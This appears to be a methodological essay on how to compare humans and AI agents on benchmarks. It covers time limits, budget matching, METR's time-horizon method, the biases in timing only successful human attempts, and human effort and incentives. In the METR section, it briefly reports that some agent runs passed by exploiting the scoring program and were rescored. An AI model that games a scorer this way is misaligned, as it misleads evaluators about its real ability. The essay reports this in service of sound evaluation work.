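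Models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration, but the best models' compute multipliers on the same runs have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. The two rates can differ this much because scores rise more slowly later in a run, so a small gain in score can save many hours. Suppose an expert's score rises from 0.9 at hour 20 to 1.0 at hour 40, and a model's score is always 10% higher than the expert's. The model ends only 10% ahead, but it reaches the expert's final score at about hour 22, which gives a compute multiplier of 1.8.

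### Giving agents more time

Agents can gain a lot from a longer time limit when the task requires trial and error. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write training tasks for another model. Each new task had to be valid and differ from an existing task while drawing out similar behaviour, and the other model had to solve it in one to four of six attempts. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes, improving on all three groups of tasks.

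The likely reason is that an agent can't tell how hard its draft is without running the other model on it, and 45 minutes allows few rounds of testing and revision. But the longer runs also used Kimi K3's highest reasoning setting, while the shorter ones used the default. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that the score rises, not that quadrupling the time triples it.

The extra time did not lower Kimi K3's cost per usable task, which was $11.88 under the short limit and $12.62 under the long one. The published costs imply that about 19% of short runs and 60% of long runs produced a usable task. Four independent short runs would produce at least one about 56% of the time, or less often if failures cluster on the same hard assignments. One long run was therefore only slightly more likely to produce a usable task than four short ones, assuming someone could pick out the usable result.

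The long run has a clearer advantage in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks. The paper compares one long run with splitting the same time among several shorter runs and keeping the one that scored best during development. The long run won by 13 points on training a model and by 7 to 8 points on designing buildings and aircraft, and the two approaches tied on page layout and gap-filling. Returns still diminish within a run. On two of the tasks, the score rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of the time and by 2 in the last quarter.

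More time can also make the result worse. On the aircraft task, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a redshift estimation task where the effect of extra time depended on how much information the agents had. The task was scored by R², where 1 is perfect and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. With more time, the score of agents with the least information fell from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they went further with a wrong approach. Agents with more information used the extra time to improve from −0.61 to −0.38.

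A longer time limit matters only if the agent uses the extra time. In two case studies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that the agents left most of their budgets unused, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. On *OWE-Bench*'s aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked for the same number of hours and got the same score whether the researchers told it that it had eight hours or sixteen. Kimi K3 used 139 of its 180 minutes on average. Reports should therefore give the time each solver spent as well as the time allowed.

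However, measuring the effect of a time limit requires an experiment that varies the limit, not just a comparison of how long agents ran. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared nine agents on open scientific problems and found that, on the same problem, agents that ran for longer tended to pass fewer checks. This mostly reflects differences between the agents, because some of the slowest were also among the weakest. It doesn't show that stopping a given agent earlier would improve its results.

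### Ways to match human and model budgets

A researcher who wants to give people and models equal budgets has to choose what to hold equal, and that choice greatly affects the size of the model's budget.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same office tasks. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. Across all tasks, people charged $24.79 on average, while an agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent could therefore make about 8 attempts in the time a person takes to make one, or about 28 with the same number of actions. For the same money, it could make about 26 attempts with GPT-4o or 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.

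These differences can easily determine who scores higher. A model that solves a task on 20% of independent attempts would solve it at least once in 8 attempts 83% of the time, and in 26 attempts more than 99% of the time. To benefit, it would have to recognise which attempt was right, which is more realistic when answers are easy to check.

| What is equal | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
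| --- | --- | --- |
| Clock time | Who gets further before a deadline? | A model's speed depends on its hardware, and it can run many copies at once. |
| Actions | Who makes better use of each step? | A person's click and a model's tool call are different units. |
| Money | Who achieves more for the same cost? | Prices and wages vary, and software changes can cut a model's costs. |
| Each side's plateau | Who does better when the budget is no constraint? | It is expensive to reach, and solvers may stop for other reasons. |

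Clock time is the easiest budget to match between humans and models, and VeriWeb's 12-minute limit is a rough attempt to do so. Matching clock time suits a reader who needs an answer by a deadline. It is a poor way to measure ability, because a faster server would raise the model's score under a tight limit without changing the model.

Action counts are hard to compare between people and agents, although matching by actions sounds closer to a measure of search skill. People demonstrating VeriWeb's solutions averaged 272.5 steps per task, counting every scroll and key press, while browser-operating agents averaged between 19 and 57 actions. *VeriWeb* warns against comparing these counts. Matching by actions works better between two models in the same harness, where an action means the same thing for both.

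An employer choosing between a model and an expert would want to compare them at equal cost. On TasteVal, an average run cost $282 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including processor costs for both and the expert's salary at $119 an hour. An equal-cost comparison would therefore give the model 32 runs for each expert attempt, which Jaffe and Sherburn think could raise its performance significantly. Such a comparison can be unstable, because small software changes can greatly alter a model's cost. In their preliminary tests, a small change to how their software reused earlier text cut the cost of the model under test about fivefold without changing its measured performance.

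The fourth approach gives each side more budget until its score stops rising. The score at that point, where the curve F(t) flattens, is closest to what people usually mean by ability. WideSearch approximates this approach for people by letting them decide when they are done. But a score can also stop rising because the solver quits. GLM-5.3 scored the same at eight and sixteen hours, but it never used the additional hours, so its score might have risen if something had kept it working.

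K-BrowseComp used none of these matches. Doubling the search limit barely helped the two models that Lee and colleagues tested, while most human attempts were still unfinished at thirty minutes. If GPT-5.5 resembled those two models, a larger budget for both GPT-5.5 and the human participants would have helped the humans more.

### Measuring several budgets

Reporting scores at several budgets lets readers choose the human time limit and model cost that fit their own situation, rather than rely on one researcher's choice, and see whether the ranking changes between budgets. In RE-Bench, agents scored four times as high as experts at two hours, but only half as high at 32 hours. A reader who saw only one of these results wouldn't know that the ranking reverses.

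Current models can also swap ranks as the time limit grows. *ScienceIDE* (2026) plotted the success of 15 agents on scientific programming tasks over one hour. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Anthropic's Fable 25.9%. Between minutes 20 and 60, Fable gained 11.8 points and Astra gained 2.0, with Fable taking the lead at about 31 minutes. Fable cost $7.90 per task and Astra $3.56, so a comparison at equal cost could restore Astra's lead. *OWE-Bench* found a similar pattern on its engineering tasks. Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, and Claude models gained more as the limit grew.

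*ScienceIDE* gave every agent up to an hour and plotted what it had solved by each minute, while *OWE-Bench* set time limits of different lengths. The *ScienceIDE* method takes much less running time, because one long run supplies the whole curve. But agents, like people, may work differently when they expect more time, so an agent's score ten minutes into an hour-long run can understate what it would achieve under a ten-minute limit.

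Setting the limits in advance avoids this problem but requires separate runs for each limit. *TML-Bench* (2026) did this for data-science competitions, with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, on the grounds that producing a quick first solution and improving it over time are different abilities. A run that exceeded its limit counted as a timeout even if it had already saved a submission, so the shortest limit also tested whether an agent could keep track of time.

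For people, a workable compromise is to set one long time limit and record their answers at several points. VeriWeb could have given its five annotators two hours per task and saved their answers at 12, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. All 50 tasks would have taken at most 100 hours of work, compared with 10 hours for the 12-minute trial. The results would show whether people new to the tasks approach 100% with enough time, and roughly when they overtake the agents.

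## Studies that record how long people take

Researchers can record how long people take to solve each task and use that time as the measure of difficulty, instead of counting how many people meet a deadline. They then look at how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The result is in minutes or hours, which are easier to compare across benchmarks than solve rates under different deadlines. Deadlines still matter because some participants would never finish, but they affect the measured times, where their effect is harder to see than in solve rates.

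### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has used this approach since March 2025, mostly for programming. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score, including those in RE-Bench. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times). Where METR has no reliable measurements, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed when checking the task.

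Each model attempts every task six times, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them where necessary. METR then fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to the model's results. In terms of the logarithm of human time, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵝ)

Here t is the human time for the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

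In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the human time at which models succeeded 80% of the time was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. That ratio corresponds to a β of about 0.86. For a model with a two-hour horizon, the curve then gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Model's predicted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 35 seconds | 99% |
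| 12 minutes | 88% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 12% |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would depend on very short tasks, which are hard to time reliably, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

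The original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, doubling every three and a half months. The same article, by one of the method's main authors, warns that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

METR also defines task length narrowly. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work, and it applies the same reasoning to searching ten million words of text for a few specific items. The search for the Baltic librarian is partly like this, since one person could check the Polish ports while another checked the Estonian ones. A three-hour web search and three hours of debugging may therefore be hard for different reasons, and a horizon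 measured on one may not apply to the other.

### Timing only the people who succeed

METR's human times exclude failed attempts. In the original study, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. Attempts that ended without an answer are censored, and dropping them makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that solving times on each task are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that about two-thirds of people take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. Everyone works until they succeed or reach an eight-hour limit.

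| True median time | Share who finish within eight hours | Geometric mean of the successful times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 92% | 1.7 hours |
| 4 hours | 76% | 2.6 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 3.6 hours |
| 16 hours | 24% | 4.4 hours |
| 32 hours | 8% | 5.1 hours |

The longest task takes sixteen times as long as the shortest, but its measured time is only three times the shortest task's measured time. No measured time can exceed eight hours, however hard the task is.

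This error would make a model's horizon look too short. A model that solves half of the tasks labelled 4.4 hours would actually be solving half of the tasks that take a typical professional 16 hours. Another error would make the horizon look too long. METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long experts take, because its contractors start without the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, and only the first grows with the length of the task.

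Averaging in the time spent on failed attempts can still underestimate how long a task takes, because people often fail quickly. In the human study in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), successful attempts lasted a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9 minutes, so the median for all attempts, 7.4 minutes, is lower than the median for successes alone. But a failed attempt that ends after six minutes doesn't show that the task takes six minutes. To estimate the time without bias, researchers have to treat such attempts as censored, or at least publish the share of people who failed alongside the time of those who succeeded.

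*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the failures by comparing a model's success rate with people's success rate on tasks of the same length, instead of requiring 50% at every length. If 24% of professionals finish a 16-hour task and a model solves it 40% of the time, the model is ahead of them, even though the task lies beyond its 50% horizon. On this measure, the post forecasts that models will reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR has given its human success rates less weight because participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. If so, the 24% could reflect people's willingness to spend two days on the task more than their ability to solve it.

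### The longest tasks are the least certain

Models have improved so much that METR's estimates now depend heavily on its longest tasks. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the task set with 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

The task set soon had too few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks are in the 16-hour range. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's results page now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

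The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks more often have guessed times than measured ones. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore doesn't take the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. The estimate's 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours.

When a model solves most of the available tasks, the fitted curve extends beyond most of the data, so small choices in the fitting matter more. In March 2026, METR reported correcting a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

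The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family would have seemed to improve unusually fast while its horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes.

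*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, from 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. It is also harder to time people on open-ended tasks, because no program can decide when a person has succeeded, so the measured time depends on how demanding the judges are.

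### Estimating human time from model results

Paying experts to spend days on each new set of tasks is expensive. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) therefore try to predict human times from the results of AI models, which are much cheaper to collect.

The first step uses a two-parameter model from item response theory. It gives each AI model j an ability θⱼ, and each task i a difficulty bᵢ and a discrimination aᵢ, which describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

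P(model j solves task i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Liu and colleagues estimate all the parameters together from a table of successes and failures covering several benchmarks.

These difficulties have no natural unit, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The second step supplies a unit by fitting a straight line to the tasks that people have been timed on, where hᵢ is the human time:

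log hᵢ = slope × bᵢ + intercept

For this step, Liu and colleagues used METR's original 170 tasks. Human time rose by a factor of about 2.26 with each extra unit of difficulty. The fitted line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), but the tasks range from single computer operations to long research problems, and even a rough relationship gives a high R² over such a wide range.

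For example, suppose a task of difficulty 0 takes people ten minutes, a new model has an ability of 2, and every task has a discrimination of 1.5.

| Difficulty b | Predicted human time | Model's chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 minutes | 95% |
| 1 | 23 minutes | 82% |
| 2 | 51 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 1 hour 55 minutes | 18% |

The model's 50% horizon is 51 minutes. This result depends on METR's earlier timings of people, though nobody had to time people on the new tasks.

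Liu and colleagues checked their predictions on two benchmarks. One, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real software issues that annotators had sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The predicted times rose from band to band and matched the bands better than estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 produced from the task descriptions. The two models' estimates were too close together.

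The other check used Cybench, a set of challenges from cybersecurity contests. Its human times measure how long it took for each challenge to be first solved, from under five minutes to over 24 hours. The predictions had an R² of 0.45 with these times, and 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the recorded time. Together, these figures suggest that the tasks compared were fairly similar in length. If R² refers to logged times and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, guessing the same middle value for every task would have been within a factor of two for about 81% of them. The comparison left out every task that no model solved, because the method can't estimate their difficulty reliably.

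A first-solve time is also the time of the fastest team rather than a typical one, so it depends on how many teams tried. If teams' solving times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 20 hours, the first of 10 teams would finish after two hours on average, and the first of 100 after 12 minutes. Cybench draws on four competitions, so two challenges with the same first-solve time could differ in difficulty if one competition attracted more or better teams.

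The link between benchmarks is another weak point. Only six of the models in Liu and colleagues' list have results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and only one has results on both METR's tasks and Cybench. If those few models are unusually good at one benchmark, every predicted time on it will be off by the same factor. To test the effect of missing results, Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of the data at random, and the new difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the old ones. But random deletion removes results across all models and benchmarks, so it doesn't reproduce a gap between two groups of models.

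BRIDGE estimates that the best models it covers, from late 2025, have a 50% horizon of about two hours, and that the horizon doubles every six months. This doubling time is close to METR's original estimate of seven months. Some agreement is expected, because BRIDGE set its scale with METR's human times and took its results for the older models from METR's runs.

### Tasks that are hard for only one side

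BRIDGE calculates difficulty from model results alone and converts it to human time by a fixed rule, so it can't find tasks that are easy for people but hard for models, or the reverse. If models fail a task because a button keeps moving, BRIDGE assigns it a long human time, even if anyone could click the button in a second. It also assigns a short time to a task that models solve from memory, even if a person would need a day to find the answer. Finding these errors requires timing people on the same tasks, which BRIDGE is meant to avoid.

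*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) estimates both how long its tasks take people and how hard they are for agents. The benchmark consists of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from an email account, a bank's website and an earlier report. Two annotators worked through each task and recorded how long a skilled user should need. The median was about 1.6 hours. An agent's partial score depends on how many of a task's checkpoints it passes, and the paper calls a task hard for agents if five models' average partial score was below 0.3.

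| Estimated human time | Share of tasks hard for agents | Tasks implied by the percentages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% | 29 of 38 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% | 35 of 61 |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% | 4 of 9 |

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for agents. But only 11.1% of the tasks that take people under 30 minutes were easy for agents, meaning that agents' average score was above 0.7. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that human time predicts agents' success less well on its tasks than on METR's software tasks.

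That conclusion depends on very few tasks. The percentages fit group sizes of 38, 61 and 9, which total the full 108, so 11.1% is one task out of 9. For 4 hard tasks out of 9, the 95% Wilson interval is 19% to 73%, which includes the middle group's 57.4% and ends just below the 76.3% for the longest tasks. Even the difference between the two larger groups is not quite significant at the 5% level (p is about 0.055).

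Counting only fully completed tasks gives a clearer pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that should take people under 45 minutes, and none of the models compared completed any that should take more than 163 minutes. Success falls as human time rises, as METR's curve predicts, but it starts much lower. On the curve for a two-hour horizon, a model would complete about 70% of 45-minute tasks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

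Some of the mismatch comes from the way agents see the screen. In one task, an advertisement moves around a travel site while the agent is booking. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the close button and clicks there, but the button has already moved. A person follows it with the mouse. This kind of difficulty is unrelated to how long a task takes a person, and an agent could fail because of it in the first minute of any task.

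### Four minutes for people, half an hour for some agents

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people and models took on 153 short everyday errands, including ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. The tasks use real websites, but the software blocks the final request so no order goes through. People took a median of 4 minutes 26 seconds, and nine out of ten finished within about seven and a half minutes. Models had 30 minutes. The times below are medians in minutes for people and three of the eight models.

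| Solver | Tasks completed | All runs | Successful runs | Failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | all, by design | 4.4 | 4.4 | none recorded |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 9.9 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 28.9 | 18.2 | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4 had the shortest runs because it usually stopped early, after a median of four tool calls. Timing only the successful runs makes GPT-5.4 look slower and GLM-5 look faster, because GLM-5's failures mostly hit the time limit. A median time is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate and the time spent on failures.

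All eight models took longer than people even when they succeeded, with median times between 5 and 18 minutes. On METR's tasks, agents are usually faster than people, partly because they can write a whole program at once, whereas on a shopping site they have to load each page and fill in each form as a person would.

The human times have a stronger form of the selection problem in METR's. Annotators produced them while recording the reference solution that every task needed, so a task that nobody completed could not have entered the benchmark, and there are no human failures to leave out. The errands were short for the people who prepared them, but these times don't measure how often a newcomer would finish.

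Judging by the median human time, these tasks should be easy for a current model. On METR's curve, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 94% of tasks that take people four and a half minutes. Yet no model completed more than a third of ClawBench's 153 tasks, and 68 were not completed by any of the eight. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures and found that in eight, the website had blocked the agent as a bot. In another seven, the agent had stopped just before submitting a form. Human completion times don't reflect either problem. If ClawBench were added to BRIDGE, the blocked tasks would appear to take people hours.

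### Counting actions instead of minutes in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 timed its human participants but scores models by the number of actions they take. Each environment is a small game on a grid, with several levels and no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People and models use the same few commands, so an action means the same thing for both. The time a model spends thinking between moves does not affect its score.

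In the human study, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. Testers asked them to finish after 20 minutes on each environment and stopped them at 30. A session counted as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes. Sessions that reached the 30-minute cutoff would therefore be excluded, so the 5.9-minute median for failures probably leaves out some of the longest ones.

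Ten people tried each environment, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. The published claim that people can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. If each person had a 20% chance of completing an environment, it would pass this test 62% of the time, and even with a 10% chance it would pass 26% of the time. For many environments, six or more people completed every level.

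To score a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they used and takes the middle person's count as the baseline h. If there are two middle people, it uses the slower one. A model that completes the level in a actions earns

S = (h/a)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating people. A model that never completes the level earns zero. Later levels count for more, so the score for an environment with n levels is

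E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes extra actions. In an environment with five levels, a model that completes all of them with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, while a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. Ranking the models by how many games they finish would reverse their order.

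The scores at launch in March 2026 were so low that this choice made little difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so completing a level earns at least about 4% of the credit available for it. Even Claude Opus 4.6 can therefore have completed levels worth no more than about an eighth of the total weight, so a softer formula would have raised the scores but still left them low.

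By November, the best models had closed most of the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's result of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. If the models completed every level with the same efficiency, they used about 19% and 13% more actions than the human baseline, respectively. They could also have got these scores by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

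Like METR's times, the baseline comes only from people who succeeded. If two of ten people completed a late level, the slower of those two sets the baseline, and the other eight don't affect it. A model that completes that level in twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, although it has gone further than eight of the ten people.

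## How hard people try and when they stop

A person may fail a task they could have solved. They may have lacked some background knowledge, searched badly, grown tired, or stopped trying because they would be paid the same whether or not they solved it. A solve rate depends on these factors as well as the difficulty of the questions.

Knowledge alone can make a large difference to scores. On GPQA, experts scored nearly twice as high as skilled non-experts with web access. Fatigue is harder to measure, but it could easily have affected the results of some studies. EvoBrowseComp's six evaluators spent an average of 156 hours each on questions they never solved.

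### Giving up on hard puzzles

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles from the original ARC test. On the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. The gap was about 38% on the hardest puzzles and 14% on the easiest quarter. Failed attempts were also shorter than successful ones in ARC-AGI-3's human study.

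Pooling all the puzzles hides most of this difference, because people finish easy puzzles faster and solve them more often. In the pooled data, failed attempts were only about 8% shorter than successful ones.

Some failures look like low effort. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people made a median of 16 edits to the answer grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Adjusting for the number of edits reduced the 27% gap to about 13%. But people can also fail quickly because they are confident in a wrong answer. The data also don't identify participants, so much the same pattern could come from a few hasty people who did badly on everything or from many people who gave up on hard puzzles.

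### What a participant gains by continuing

Wang explains giving up with a rule from research on decision-making, which is to continue only while the next step is worth more than it costs:

E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] > κ

Here sₜ is the state of the search after t minutes, V(sₜ) is the value of stopping then with the best answer so far, and κ is the amount subtracted for another minute of search.

The rule shows why pay matters. Suppose ten more minutes of searching would raise a participant's chance of finding the answer by five percentage points, and they could earn $3 elsewhere in that time. A $10 bonus for a correct answer makes those ten minutes worth only $0.50, so someone who cares only about money should quit. The bonus would have to exceed $60 to make continuing worthwhile. With a fixed fee per question, continuing earns nothing. Hourly pay removes the reason to leave, but it rewards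 sitting at the computer as much as searching. Many participants also enjoy solving problems or want to do a good job, so people quit less readily than these calculations suggest.

Experiments with performance pay have had modest results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for correct ratings did not raise raters' overall accuracy, whether or not they had help from AI. Raters were more accurate with the bonus on examples that an AI model had got wrong, which seem to have been harder for people too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) offered £0.75 to the top 10% of annotators and found no benefit. If everyone had the same chance of winning, the offer was worth 7.5 pence per person. The paper suggests that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that annotators were already doing their best.

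In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), people competed to solve detective cases, and the winner of each case received double pay. The paper suggests that this may have discouraged players who expected to lose. Taking 75 minutes per case instead of 50 was associated with a score about 0.60 higher, compared with an average score of 1.43. The extra time may have improved the scores, or more able players may have chosen to work longer.

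None of these three studies varied the pay for long web searches, where quitting saves a participant much more time than it does on a one-minute judgement. Researchers have little other evidence to guide how they set pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI and found that the most common bonuses were performance-based, but that researchers chose the amounts by rule of thumb.

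### Rules for when to stop

The stopping rule can change the solve rate even if the people and questions stay the same. For example, if a searcher has a 10% chance of finding the answer in every ten minutes of work, however long they have already searched, they have about a 47% chance of finding it within one hour and a 72% chance within two.

| Stopping rule | Time spent if the search fails | Solve rate |
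| --- | --- | --- |
| Free choice, and the person quits after 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 19% |
| Maximum of 30 minutes, with no early quitting | 30 minutes | 27% |
| Minimum of two hours, after which the person quits at once | 2 hours | 72% |

A strict time limit makes the cost of a study predictable. If nobody may quit early, every unanswered attempt also lasts equally long. BrowseComp-V3 had a 30-minute limit but let people stop when they did not expect to find a reliable answer, so someone might have searched for only five minutes before leaving a question unanswered.

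Setting a minimum time before participants can give up doesn't ensure that they keep trying for that long. LiveBrowseComp required at least two hours and paid about $9.60 an hour. A participant who lost hope after forty minutes could have waited out the remaining time.

Letting people decide when to stop, as WideSearch did, is closest to how people work outside a study. But the solve rate then depends on how patient each person is and how well they can tell whether their answer is finished.

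### Seven people on 30 long searches

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) combined several of these rules. It had seven people attempt 30 of its 130 long web-search tasks, with three people on each task. Nobody attempted a task that they had written or reviewed. Participants first had to pass two simpler trial tasks, on which the researchers gave them feedback.

Participants could not give up during the first 30 minutes. After that, they could quit if they saw no clear path to the answer, and after an hour they could quit even if they saw one. They worked only in a browser, without AI tools, and had to give a source for every claim. They recorded their screens, and a browser extension logged which sites they visited and for how long.

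| | People | OpenAI Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed in full, per attempt | 54% | 28% |
| Average partial score | 79% | 54% |
| Tasks that at least one of three attempts completed | 83% | 40% |
| Average time | 18.4 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

OpenAI Deep Research was the best of the ten AI systems in the study, which dates from the first half of 2025. Its success rates cover 120 tasks, but the human success rates cover only 30 of those, so the comparison is not based on the same set of tasks.

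Because three people attempted each task, a reader can separate failures of the person from failures that the task might explain. The percentages work out to 49 successes and 41 failures in 90 attempts, with at least one person completing 25 of the 30 tasks. The five tasks that nobody completed account for 15 of the failures. The other 26 failures, 63% of the total, happened on tasks that another participant completed under the same rules. With only one person per task, a reader could not have ruled out that those tasks were too hard or broken.

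The limits on quitting probably affected few attempts, since the time per task ranged from 8 to 44 minutes and averaged less than the 30-minute minimum. When the researchers checked one human answer per task, they found no missing items. The most common error was breaking a condition stated in the task. One participant, asked for datasets from American universities, included one from the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada. On a task about news articles, every participant overlooked some detail, while most of the AI systems did better.

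*Mind2Web 2* attributes such mistakes to fatigue and limited working memory. Comparing each person's early and late tasks would help test whether fatigue was a cause. A longer minimum time before giving up would not have prevented the mistakes, because people could submit a wrong answer whenever they thought they had finished.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
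| Bonus for correct answers | Gives people a reason to continue | Also rewards cheating |
| Minimum time | Prevents early quitting | Pays for hopeless searches and idle waiting |
| Screening | Removes careless or unskilled participants | Changes whom the result describes |
| Several people per question | Separates the person from the task | Multiplies the hours or reduces the number of questions |
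| Activity logs | Show whether people were searching | Intrude on privacy and take time to review |

The rules of a bonus affect when people answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) added $0.10 to a participant's bonus for a correct answer, deducted $0.10 for a wrong one and changed nothing for "unsure". Guessing then raises the expected bonus only if the participant is more than 50% confident, or if their bonus has already fallen to zero and they have nothing to lose. On a search benchmark, this scheme would discourage wild guesses, but it would also lead people to leave some questions blank when their hunch was correct. A fair comparison would need to give the model the same choice.

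The same study made people wait before answering. The wait was the time an average reader would need to read the text, plus up to ten seconds. This works when researchers can estimate the necessary time from a word count, but they can't estimate the time needed to search for the Baltic librarian that way.

Studies that measure completion time need people to work quickly without becoming careless. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) gave each office task to two annotators and based their daily bonuses partly on relative speed. Reviewers sent poor work back, and the time spent on revisions counted towards the total, so rushing could increase an annotator's total time and reduce their bonus.

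Screening raises the measured solve rate by changing who takes part. If half of the applicants can solve 30% of a benchmark's questions and the other half 10%, the average is 20%. With LiveBrowseComp's entry test for question writers, which requires solving at least two of ten questions, about 85% of the stronger applicants and 26% of the weaker ones would pass, and participants would average 25%. That is a reasonable figure for competent searchers, but not for the whole applicant pool. Screening for attention or honesty should change the population less than screening for skill, though careful people may also search better.

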